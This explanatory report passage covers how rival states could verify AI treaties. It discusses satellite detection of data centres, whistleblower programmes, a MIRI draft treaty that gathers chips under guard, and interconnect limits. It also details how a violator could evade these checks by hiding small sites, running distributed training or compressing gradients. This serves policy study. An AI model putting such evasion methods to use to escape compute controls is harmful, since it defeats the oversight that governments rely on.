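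Outside observation works best when the rule concerns something outdoors. The Federation of American Scientists describes a case in which observers could check a limit on gas turbines without entering the building or trusting the company's records. xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines at its first Colossus data centre in Memphis, but aerial photographs showed 35 in April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

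Rivals could base an AI agreement on limits that each side can check by satellite. They could cap the cooling capacity of any one site, for example, or stop building new sites above 100 MW. These limits would be crude, because a company could put better chips into the same building. The missile agreements of 1972 were crude in a similar way. They limited launchers, which satellites could count, but not the number of warheads on each missile.

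### Why small sites are the hardest problem

Crude limits on large sites do little about small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under some form of control. They divide the task into three problems:

- **Escape from control:** a site under monitoring breaks the rules.
- **Uncontrolled acquisition:** new chips leave the factory and go somewhere without monitoring.
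- **Hidden capacity:** chips that already exist are at a site nobody has declared.

All three become harder as the limit on computing falls, but at very different rates. Monitoring a known site means monitoring each of its chips, so a lower limit adds sites and raises costs, but the method still works. As a last resort, someone can cut the building's power.

New chips are also fairly easy to track, because few companies can make them or their parts. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and Taiwan's TSMC produces almost all advanced processors. Koopmanschap and Barten reason that the parties could halt production if they lost track of it. This argument is weaker for chips made in China, where the government controls access to the factories, but even a secret chip factory would be larger and more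 conspicuous than the data centre it supplied.

A hidden site has no such minimum size. The table shows how its outward signs weaken as it gets smaller. It assumes 1.3 kilowatts per H100, not counting the building's cooling, because Nvidia's standard eight-H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. The third column assumes each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful arithmetic operations per second, about 40% of its maximum, for 290 days.

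| H100 chips | Power | Operations in 290 days | What stands outside | Would satellites find it if nobody hid it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 10²⁷ | Large arrays of cooling equipment | Yes |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 10²⁶ | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant, on a fairly small building | Usually |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 10²⁵ | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Seldom |
| 100 | 0.13 MW | 10²⁴ | Ordinary air-conditioning units | No |

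If an agreement lowers its limit on training computation tenfold, a violator needs a site only one tenth the size. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which limit the computation in a single training run. Two set the limit at 10²⁷ operations, one at 10²⁵ and one at 10²⁴. To break a limit of 10²⁷ within 290 days, a state would need more than 100,000 H100s, housed in a very conspicuous building. It could break a limit of 10²⁴ in the same time with little more than 100, which fit into a 12-metre shipping container.

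Detection from space becomes unreliable below about 10 MW, mainly because large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. In the US, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres, so a row of cooling towers beside it would be unusual. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same chillers as a supermarket.

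A test by the researcher Joshua Clymer fits this pattern. His image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size. Because four is a small number and intelligence agencies may well do better, the 10 MW boundary is a rough guide to what amateurs can detect.

The amount of computing a 10 MW site can hold also depends on its chips. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so a 10 MW site with the same equipment would hold fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's newer B200 chips need about a third as much power for the same work, so a 10 MW site using them could hold about 14,000. China's less efficient chips make its sites easier to find than American sites of equal capability. But every improvement in efficiency lets a violator fit more computing below the boundary.

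Smaller data centres are also easier to confuse with other buildings, because many more buildings resemble them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. With a threshold of 0.1 MW, the search also has to include ordinary shops, clinics and cold stores, which number in the millions in the US alone. A test that wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites would produce 13 false alarms among 1,300 large data centres, few enough for analysts to look into each one, but 10,000 among a million smaller buildings.

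Electricity records might narrow the search, because AI chips often run day and night while most offices do not. A constant 13 MW load is noticeable, though smelters, paper mills and bitcoin mines have similar ones. A 0.13 MW load looks like that of a business with large refrigerators. The observer would also need records from the other country's power companies, and a violator could stay out of those records by generating its own electricity.

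Weak detection methods are more likely to find a site when combined. If a satellite search has a 15% chance of finding a site and a study of power use has an independent 15% chance, together they have a chance of 1 − 0.85², or about 28%. In the earlier example of a state with 10 to gain and 40 to lose, this would be just enough to deter. But the two chances may not be independent. An underground site with its own generator might escape both searches, and the observer would then have to rely on someone who works there to reveal it.

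### Hiding on purpose

This assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state tries to hide its data centres, Koopmanschap and Barten think that those with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could also go unnoticed, though the largest of these would be difficult to hide. A hidden data centre could be in a mine or an ordinary factory, with its own power supply. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser concluded that putting data centres under the sea is a comparatively unlikely way to evade a treaty, because underground or disguised sites on land would be easier.

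Sales records provide another kind of limit. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, counting in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. They also report that 15% of the total is at known locations. That figure matches Epoch's first map, from November 2025, but it was out of date when their paper appeared in July 2026, since Epoch had located 26% of the same total by the end of March.

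Of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents not traced to a company, Epoch attributes 1.12 million to China and the rest to small and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. This is a weak limit on the size of a secret data centre, because a million is nearly as many as Colossus 2 has. The parties could tighten the limit by tracing more chips to known buildings before an agreement begins, while most owners have no reason to hide them.

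### What a known site computes

Even with a perfect map of its rival's data centres, a state would not know what the rival was doing in them. Under the table's assumptions, the chips at Horinger could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks. The cooling towers would look much the same if the chips were used to answer questions from Huawei's customers instead.

Intercepted communications are unlikely to show what a data centre is being used for. The chips constantly exchange results during a training run, but Koopmanschap and Barten note that this traffic stays on the site's internal network. Only a modest amount of data enters or leaves the site, and the operator can cut the connection or make the traffic look routine. Epoch often cannot tell even which company is using an American data centre, because rental contracts tend to be secret. A site can also run many jobs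 for different customers, and one training run can be spread over several sites.

A state can use outside observation to work out the most its rival could have computed at the sites it knows about. This is enough to verify an agreement that restricts how much large-scale computing each side builds, but not one that lets both sides keep their large data centres and forbids certain uses of them, as most proposals to limit training would.

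### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

One prominent plan would rely on outside observation without any agreement. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang set it out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that a state would rather sabotage a rival's AI project than let the rival gain lasting dominance or lose control of a dangerous system. If every government expects sabotage, none has much reason to try for dominance. They called this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and thought it already largely existed.

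The sabotage could start covertly, with agents tampering with training data or hackers spoiling a training run so that the model turns out disappointing. If that failed, a state could openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the building. None of this requires either side to trust the other's chips or let in an inspector.

The plan is also meant for cases that ordinary penalties cannot handle, where a state has more to gain from a violation than it could lose by being caught. Sabotage takes away the gain, but it has to succeed very often. If a state would gain 60 units from a successful bid for dominance and lose 10 from a failed one, it comes out ahead on average unless rivals stop the bid at least 60/70, or about 86%, of the time.

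Rivals can stop a bid only if they notice it in time. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, objected in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that this is harder than the plan's supporters admit. From outside, rivals can see a new data centre with a million chips a year or more in advance, but the decisive step may be a change in software. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves worry most about AI systems taking over the research that improves AI systems. A company could begin this in a building its rivals have photographed for years, using chips that were serving customers the day before.

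A state that waits for clear evidence may attack too late, but acting on weak evidence risks an attack on a harmless project. Suppose one large AI project in ten is a real bid for dominance, and warning signs appear in 80% of real bids and 20% of ordinary projects. Out of 100 projects, 8 real bids and 18 ordinary projects would show the signs. A state that attacked whenever it saw them would hit an ordinary project in 18 cases out of 26, and each mistake could start a war.

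Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on espionage as well as satellites, and expect it to reveal much of what happens inside AI projects. They also argue that states can use the threat of sabotage to demand openness, including inspections, so that rivals can spare data centres that only serve consumers. They model this openness on the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, under which members flew unarmed aircraft over each other's territory to look for military preparations.

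The threat might well persuade a reluctant government to negotiate. But the Open Skies aircraft were photographing tanks and airfields, and aerial photographs of the cooling towers at Horinger would not show what the chips inside were computing. Inspectors would have to go inside to establish that, and the two sides would again have to agree on whose hardware to trust. The Open Skies treaty also depended on goodwill that did not last, as the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

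Until such inspections exist, the threat of sabotage could make outside observation less effective. A government that expects attacks on its data centres has good reason to bury them, disguise them or divide them into smaller ones. It also has less reason to publish the permits and company reports that Epoch's map depends on.

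## Whistleblowers, interviews and informants

Some of the people who work in a data centre know what it is for, even if it looks ordinary from above. Baker and colleagues describe three ways for a rival state to learn from them. Whistleblower programmes let staff report a violation deliberately. In interviews with inspectors, staff may reveal a violation unintentionally. National intelligence uses informants, spies, hacking and intercepted messages, and is the only one of the three that does not need the other state's cooperation.

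All three methods rely on how hard it is for a large group to keep a secret. None needs a trusted chip, so they are all grade 0. They could also start quickly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as feasible in under a year.

### What staff need to see

In the earlier example, state A committed to a record for 3 March that read "all chips: customer requests, model 7", but the record could have been false from the start. A hardware anchor could show whether it was, and so could an engineer who spent that day on a secret training run. But unless the engineer sees the record, they may not know that A told B anything false.

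Baker and colleagues propose a low-tech reading room for this. A loads a personal computer with its declarations, including its training code and a list of how much computing each project received. The engineer reads the parts about their own work. A representative of each state supervises from where neither can see the screen, so B learns no secrets and A cannot watch what the engineer reads. B also takes a hash from the computer to check that these are the same declarations A made elsewhere.

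This brings back the problem of trusted hardware, but only for one computer. A rigged computer could show the engineer a true record and give B the hash of a false one. The two sides could avoid most of the risk by buying an ordinary laptop at random from a shop in a third country and destroying it afterwards, which nobody could do with a data centre full of AI chips.

Which staff would notice a violation depends on what it is. The table condenses a list by Baker and colleagues.

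| Violation | People who would probably know |
|---|---|
| False declaration about a model or its tests | Researchers who did the declared work, and officials who ordered the deception |
| Secret use of a declared data centre | Engineers on the secret job, and staff who manage the computers |
| Undeclared data centre | Builders, guards, maintenance workers, chip and power suppliers, purchasing staff |
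| Tampering with monitoring equipment | Hardware security specialists, and perhaps chip factory staff |

The specialists in the last row are few enough that inspectors could offer most of them a chance to talk. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students.

### Getting a message past a hostile state

Encrypted messages are of little use to an employee whose government has put a camera over their desk or tampered with their computer. Baker and colleagues therefore want employees to meet the other side in person. B would run a guarded building near A's offices, and A would have to send its relevant staff there regularly. If they all go and stay for the same length of time, a visit does not identify anyone as a whistleblower.

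A might leave the best-informed people off the list or send impostors in their place. B could compare the list with scientific publications and social media, and test whether visitors know what someone in their job should know. Each impostor could also expose the deception. Large suppliers are harder to cover. The chipmaker TSMC has around 100,000 employees, so only the most relevant could visit regularly.

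The two states would agree beforehand on what staff may say. An employee could describe a violation in general terms and suggest where to look, but could not hand over models, data or code. The states would also limit what inspectors may ask. State A could ask its staff afterwards whether state B's inspectors had tried to learn trade secrets.

Someone who reports a powerful government may need to leave the country. Baker and colleagues suggest asylum, and Harack and colleagues describe permanent sanctuary for the source and their family in a country aligned with neither side. They also mention an option that would let sources stay at home. A large group would answer questions on a computer over many days, and the system would release only anonymous results at the end.

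Financial rewards can also encourage people to come forward. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Baker and colleagues would pay only when someone can independently confirm the allegation, because paying for any accusation would encourage people to make false ones.

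### Interviews and espionage

Interviews do not require a willing source. An inspector can ask six engineers separately what they worked on in March, then compare their answers with one another and with A's declaration. If A has told them to lie, all six must know the same story well enough to give matching answers about its details. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit.

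A reliable lie detector would make interviews much stronger, but none exists. Scher proposes sponsoring research into one and treating even weak signals as a reason to investigate further. Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing the technology, because governments could abuse it.

Intelligence agencies can look for sources whom A would never send to an interview. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. Smaller countries might also rely on the great powers' spying, since the United States and China each have strong reasons to expose the other's violations.

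Secret information is often hard to use without exposing its source. If B publishes a fact that only six people in A knew, A's investigators can narrow their search to those six. B may therefore be certain that A is cheating but unable to convince its allies without endangering the source. Harack and colleagues call this the disclosure dilemma.

### The chance that somebody talks

A simple model shows how the chance of disclosure grows with the number of people in a secret project. Suppose each of *n* people has a probability *p* of disclosing it in any one year, whatever the others do. As with random checks of records, the chance of at least one disclosure that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

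If *p* is 0.1%, a project of 500 people has a 39% chance of exposure in one year and a 78% chance over three years. A project of 50 people has a 5% chance in one year. The 0.1% is illustrative, because nobody has measured how often people expose secret AI projects.

Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three AI systems from 2023 and 2024, and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. If projects of those sizes had been secret violations, the model would give yearly chances of 25%, 41% and 71%. The counts leave out most builders and suppliers, but they include many people who knew only a small part of the work.

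The model assumes that people decide independently, which is doubtful because colleagues share a government, an employer and often a view of the rival. Suppose there is an even chance that the whole workforce is too loyal or too frightened to talk, in which case *p* is zero, and that *p* is otherwise 0.2%. The average is still 0.1%, but the chance that a 500-person project comes to light within three years falls from 78% to 48%, and it cannot exceed 50% however long the project runs.

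A government can also lower *p* by vetting and surveilling its staff. If *p* fell to 0.01%, a project of 500 people would be no more likely to leak than an ordinary project of 50. The value of *p* probably also differs between countries. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic that month and publicly accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Chinese officials could read about this in the news. The US government can't expect Chinese researchers to be so outspoken, so regular private meetings would probably do more to expose violations by China than violations by the US.

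Compartments, in which each employee learns only what the job requires, reduce the number of people who know enough to report a violation. If only 40 of the 500 know that they are breaking an agreement, the yearly chance of disclosure drops to 4%. The reading room is meant to counter this by letting employees compare the declarations with their own work. If 300 people recognise the violation this way, the chance rises to 26%.

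The most lasting threat to these methods is that AI systems may replace the people who could reveal a violation. A project that needs 50 people instead of 500 loses most of its potential whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues expect some human leaders, data centre workers and overseers to remain even if AI does all the engineering. They also suggest that these AI systems could be trained to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A violator could remove that training, but somebody would have to do it or order it, and that person could reveal it.

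### Dimona, Natanz and Iraq

One insider can reveal a great deal about a secret nuclear programme, as Mordechai Vanunu did in 1986. Vanunu, a technician, had worked for about nine years at Israel's secret nuclear site near Dimona and taken some 60 photographs inside it. The *Sunday Times* published his account on 5 October. Experts who studied the material concluded that Israel might have 100 to 200 nuclear weapons, far more than most outsiders had thought. Israel had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the programme he exposed did not violate it. Before the account was published, Israeli agents had lured Vanunu from London to Rome and abducted him. He spent 18 years in prison.

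Vanunu had no guarantee of asylum and no guarded building to visit. His case also suggests that a violator has to worry about technicians as well as senior scientists. But Israel had kept the details of its programme secret for about two decades, although many people must have worked on it.

The second case shows how a tip can make other evidence more useful. In August 2002 an Iranian exile group announced that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. By December a research institute in Washington had published satellite images of both sites. When IAEA officials visited Natanz in February 2003, they saw a uranium enrichment plant with more than 100 centrifuges already in place. The exiles' source is still disputed. American intelligence probably knew about Natanz already, but everyone else learned where to look from the exiles' announcement.

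Such a tip would be even more valuable for AI, because satellites cannot pick out a site with 1,000 H100s among a million similar buildings. An inspector with the address would need to visit only that building.

Human sources can also be wrong or dishonest. Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer, sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. American officials gave him the code name Curveball. Secretary of State Colin Powell used his story at the United Nations on 5 February 2003, six weeks before the invasion of Iraq, although the CIA did not question Janabi itself until 2004. The laboratories did not exist, and in 2011 Janabi told the *Guardian* that he had lied to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

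An official British review in 2004 found that checks after the Iraq war had cast doubt on a high proportion of Britain's human sources on Iraqi weapons. Asylum and rewards attract both honest witnesses and people with something to gain from a false story. An AI agreement would therefore need a way to check an accusation before anyone acts on it, such as a right to inspect the site at short notice.

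### Research that leaves few traces

Some proposed agreements would restrict AI research itself, on the grounds that better algorithms could make up for a limit on chips. Scher listed 28 possible ways for states to verify such restrictions. Many of them, including whistleblowers and search warrants, need no evidence from chips.

Monitoring computing power is a poor way to detect this kind of violation. Scher cites a finding that developers tested about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips. Eight H100s fit in a single server, and Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster of that size. But ideas that work in small tests often fail in large models, so a serious project would eventually need more chips and become easier to notice.

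AI experts are easier to watch than chips. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people can advance the most capable models. An intelligence agency could notice when several of them change jobs or stop publishing. Something similar happened in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He correctly guessed that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin about it.

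Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering are probably the most effective methods for detecting covert projects. But in the disclosure model, a team of 20 would have only a 2% chance of exposure in a year. Making the research a crime might help by deterring people from joining. Scher guesses that this would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

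Known AI companies would need different checks. Scher prefers automated review, in which an AI system reads all of a company's code and reports only forbidden research to inspectors. Inspectors would need to be sure that the review program ran correctly and received all the code, which again requires a computer that both sides trust. A grade 0 alternative is to station human auditors inside the company, as the US nuclear regulator has done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. A cheaper measure is to have at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no forbidden research is under way. Scher thinks this would not stop a highly competent violator, but at least five employees would have to lie in a signed statement to hide the research.

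These methods become harder to use once AI systems can do the research. A violator would then need only computing power and a copy of a capable model. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge.

### Whom the law protects now

A US employee who warns the government about a dangerous AI model may have no legal protection. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that most whistleblower laws for private-sector workers cover reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing, while many of the gravest AI risks are not yet illegal. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill before Congress, would protect AI workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security. In June 2026, its sponsors proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence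 bill, but neither had become law by late August.

California's AI law, SB 53, protects whistleblowers' safety warnings only if the risk is catastrophic, meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Winshell reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that late amendments also narrowed whom the law covers. *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), by the whistleblower support group AIWI, notes that the federal bill's ban on retaliation does not cover immigration or visa status, which may deter employees on visas from speaking up.

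OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the beginning of October 2026, two days after its president signed a voluntary accord that calls for independent evaluators. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) reports that one of the researchers had been a contact for an outside evaluator. Another says he was told that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to speak frankly to an inspector.

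The European Union offers broader protection. A 2019 directive protects people from dismissal and other retaliation for reporting breaches of many EU laws, and since August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. But that act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes, which would probably matter most for a treaty between rivals.

China has no general whistleblower law. It invites people to report offences to the authorities under various rules and promises them confidentiality, but giving state secrets or intelligence to foreigners can bring a life sentence. The counter-espionage law, which China tightened in 2023, also covers unclassified documents and data that bear on national security.

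These laws mainly protect people who report to their own authorities. An engineer in Shanghai who told an American inspector about a secret training run could be prosecuted as a spy, and so might an engineer in California who gave similar information to a Chinese inspector. Both governments would have to change their laws before the guarded building could open. Each could confirm the other's change by reading the published law, but it would be much harder to check whether the police respected it.

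Some insiders may still come forward. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with a whistleblower clause, argues that people involved in a secret project may fear what they are building.

### Whether human sources are enough

Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence as three of six layers of verification, and say that a full version of any layer could verify compliance on its own. But they also say it is unclear how reliable these three are. A state might be able to keep a violation within a small, loyal and closely watched group.

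Harack and colleagues think that when the stakes are high, a government would probably keep knowledgeable staff away from inspectors or employ only people it trusted. They also doubt that it would agree to thorough interviews, because staff might accidentally reveal other secrets. Inspectors can count chips, but they can hardly prove that they have met everyone who knows a particular fact. Harack and colleagues think interviews could be more than sufficient when little is at stake, and they expect intelligence gathering to play a supporting role in agreements that regulate AI.

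Much of this disagreement is about how small a secret project can be. Take the state that would gain 10 from a hidden data centre and lose 40 if caught, and that faces a 10% chance of detection from outside. If the project also needs 500 people and each has a 0.1% chance of talking in a year, the combined chance of detection that year is about 45%, assuming the two risks are independent. The expected penalty is then 18, which is more than the gain, so the state is better off complying. With 50 people, the combined chance is only 14% and the expected penalty is less than 6, so the state goes ahead.

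Human sources could provide much of the evidence needed to verify an agreement that bans only very large training runs, as long as such runs still take hundreds of people. They are much less useful for verifying a ban on research that 20 people can do with a few servers.

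## A draft treaty that gathers chips under guard or switches them off

A state would depend less on informants if its inspectors could count and monitor nearly all of its rival's AI chips. That is the main idea of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. MIRI is a California nonprofit which argues that building superintelligence under current conditions would most likely kill everyone.

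The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, but let people keep using existing models. The United States and China would lead it and at first be the only members of its governing council. Every sizeable group of AI chips would have to be kept in a declared building. Chips could keep running there as long as inspectors could tell what they were doing, but otherwise the owner would have to switch them off.

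### Which chips and training runs the treaty covers

The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, but not for smaller ones. They could also use up to 10²³ operations to further train models that predate the treaty. These limits were strict even in 2025, when 50 to 100 models had already passed 10²⁴. DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

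To enforce the limits, the treaty covers every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount 16 H100s have. Such a group cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few private individuals own one. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, are linked by connections faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on one job.

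Scher and colleagues chose the number 16 partly because of how long a violation would take. On fairly optimistic assumptions about speed, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit models' abilities rather than training computation, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

### Into declared buildings

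Each state would have 120 days to find its covered chips and bring them into declared buildings. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their present owners. Owners of smaller groups of chips would send them to a declared site and use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do.

Each state would also hand over a register listing the type, number, location and, where possible, serial numbers of its chips, and update it at least every 90 days. The state would give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, so that inspectors could accompany them. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors had certified their destruction. Without this rule, a state could declare working chips scrap and take them away.

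The timetable looks too optimistic. According to an appendix to the draft, governments would be monitoring all groups of chips above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. The appendix allows about two years for groups of 16 to 100, but the treaty itself gives states only 120 days.

Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared building. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Member states could normally sell each other chips, but any sale of chipmaking machines would need the consent of both the US and China. Otherwise, a country might use the treaty to build up its own chip industry and then withdraw.

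The US and the Soviet Union set a good precedent for watching a rival's factory from outside. In 1987 they agreed to give up their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. For the next 13 years, American inspectors could monitor the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors could do the same at a plant in Utah. They could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, but did not need to see the production line. Chips are harder to guard this way because a person can carry one out in a bag.

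### What inspectors can check for themselves

In the earlier example, state A has 50,000 chips in a data centre. State B's inspectors pick 300 entries from the register at random and look for those chips. If A has removed 1% of the 50,000, the inspectors have a 95% chance of finding at least one chip missing.

A might fill the gaps with dummies. To detect them, the inspectors could unplug a few chips and run a long calculation on each using their own test equipment. A dummy or a much weaker chip could not finish in time, whatever serial number it reported. Unplugging a chip erases its working memory, so A would reveal little.

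Between visits, guards and cameras at the doors would keep the count correct. Inspectors could also trace the cables leaving each room to see what the chips connect to.

Checking that chips are off is easier still. Under the treaty, an owner must cut the power if the treaty's technical body decides that inspectors cannot tell well enough what the chips are doing. A's 50,000 chips and their servers would draw about 65 MW if they were H100s. Inspectors could turn off the main switches, seal them and attach their own meters to the supply cables. To run 1,000 of the chips in secret, A would then need a hidden 1.3 MW power source and a way to remove the heat.

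None of these checks depends on what a chip reports. A maker can hide a circuit that signs false statements, but the chip still needs electricity to run. The treaty lists monitoring devices inside the chips among the methods inspectors might use, but Scher and colleagues expect good ones to take another two to five years to develop, and they rely on people at the site until then. The essential parts of the plan are therefore at grade 0.

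The US and China would not have to trust the treaty's technical body. Each would run its own verification programme, and the body would have to share everything it learned with both governments.

A shutdown, which Koopmanschap and Barten regard as the last resort at any monitored site, is easy to reverse. A government that threw out the inspectors could probably have its chips running again within days. The treaty requires a departing state to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, to hand over its covered chips or make them permanently unusable. But a state leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to comply.

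*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between the US and China in which inspectors count chips and audit data centres. In this model, a pause between equally capable countries holds only if a country that broke the pause would need a sufficiently long lead to gain a decisive advantage. Cheaper monitoring and a faster response can make the pause last longer.

Destroying the chips and the factories would give other countries far more time to respond, perhaps a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against this because the world would lose the benefits of existing AI. They mention that the two countries could instead install off-switches in each other's data centres. But each government would have to accept the kind of hardware it has most reason to reject, a foreign device that could shut down its AI industry.

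### Access in place of technology

The treaty relies on a more general argument from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which Scher wrote with Lisa Thiergart, also of MIRI. They argue that many of the best technical methods for verification do not exist yet, but that inspectors with enough physical access can often do the same job. For example, they estimate that chips able to report their location securely are at least two years away, while inspectors could count chips now. MIRI's *Summary* of the report also says that in-person inspections could start almost immediately.

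| What B wants to know | How inspectors could find out | Technology that might replace them | What A gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the chips still there? | Count them and watch the doors | Chips that report their location | The size and layout of the site |
| Are the chips off? | Cut the power and meter the cables | Chips that stop without a licence | Few secrets, but all use of the chips |
| Could they train a large model together? | Check the cables and network equipment | A secure processor that controls each chip's connections | Details of the network, and some speed |
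| Are they training one now? | Read the code | A secure monitor in or beside each chip | Possibly its models, methods and data |

Reading the code gives inspectors the most information and needs no new technology, but it exposes what A most wants to protect. Scher and Thiergart think that by the time governments need such checks, AI code and models may be as secret as the locations of nuclear weapons. They suggest that inspectors could live at the site and have only limited contact with their home country until their knowledge was out of date. That might take anything from a few months to two years, and few AI experts would want a job with those restrictions.

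The treaty would require this kind of access in one case. Before a training run of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations, the developer would have to disclose all the code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The inspectors could not take any storage devices away, but they could remember useful ideas they saw. The treaty reduces this problem by allowing only techniques from an approved list, so the inspectors should not see much that is new.

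### Limits on communication between chips

Scher and Thiergart also describe an intermediate option, in which inspectors limit how fast groups of chips can exchange data but never read the code. The limit works because training needs far more communication between chips than answering questions does.

When thousands of chips train a model, each group of chips usually works on different data. Each group calculates corrections, called gradients, for all of the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The groups then have to combine their gradients, which contain one correction for every parameter. A group that only answers questions sends and receives only text.

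Suppose inspectors divide a data centre into pods of 128 chips. The chips in a pod can communicate at full speed, but the pod's link to the outside carries only 1 megabyte (MB) per second. A pod that runs a large model might read 40,000 word fragments per second. At 17 bits each, these fragments take up 0.085 MB per second, which is well within the link's limit.

Suppose A secretly tries to train a trillion-parameter model across many pods. At two bytes per parameter, a full set of gradients is 2 terabytes, or 2 million MB. Sending it through the link once takes 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. A large training run might need 100,000 of these exchanges, which would take over 6,000 years.

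A could reduce communication between pods by letting each pod train alone for 100 steps before they exchange results, and by compressing what they send about a hundredfold. Experiments on smaller models suggest that each method works without much loss of quality. If they work equally well together, communication would fall by a factor of 10,000. The average time per step would drop from 23 days to 200 seconds, and A could finish its 100,000 steps in less than eight months.

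A link of 1 MB per second is therefore too fast. Scher and Thiergart suggest a limit of 1 megabit per second, an eighth of that speed, at which the same training run would take about five years. Ordinary text still just fits through the link, because the 40,000 word fragments use about two thirds of its capacity. Compressing the text would allow an even lower limit.

It may well become necessary to gather chips under guard or switch them off. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reported that some training methods reduce communication between chips by a factor of a thousand or more. Douillard and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind presented a method that divides a training run among distant data centres, so that a fault in one does not hold up the others. Google wants this for its own large training runs, but a violator could use the same idea to train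 a model despite slow links. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* uses a method of this type as an example of what an opponent might try.

Under these limits, loading a 405-billion-parameter model into a pod would take about 75 days at 1 megabit per second, so the pod needs a fast connection occasionally, perhaps every 48 hours. But at the usual speeds inside a data centre, A could send its 2 terabytes of gradients over that connection in 40 seconds. This would be much harder if the connection only carried data into the pod. The limits might also make models that produce images or video unusable. And because a hidden radio transmitter could carry hundreds of times more data than the link, each pod might need a metal cage around it.

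Even a perfect limit on communication would not enforce the draft treaty's threshold of 10²⁴ operations. On the treaty's assumptions about speed, a single pod of 128 H100s can reach that threshold in about three months without any outside communication. Pods would have to shrink to about 16 chips, which would make large models slower and more expensive to run. The method is better suited to a treaty with a higher threshold, since the same pod would need 25 years to reach 10²⁶ operations.

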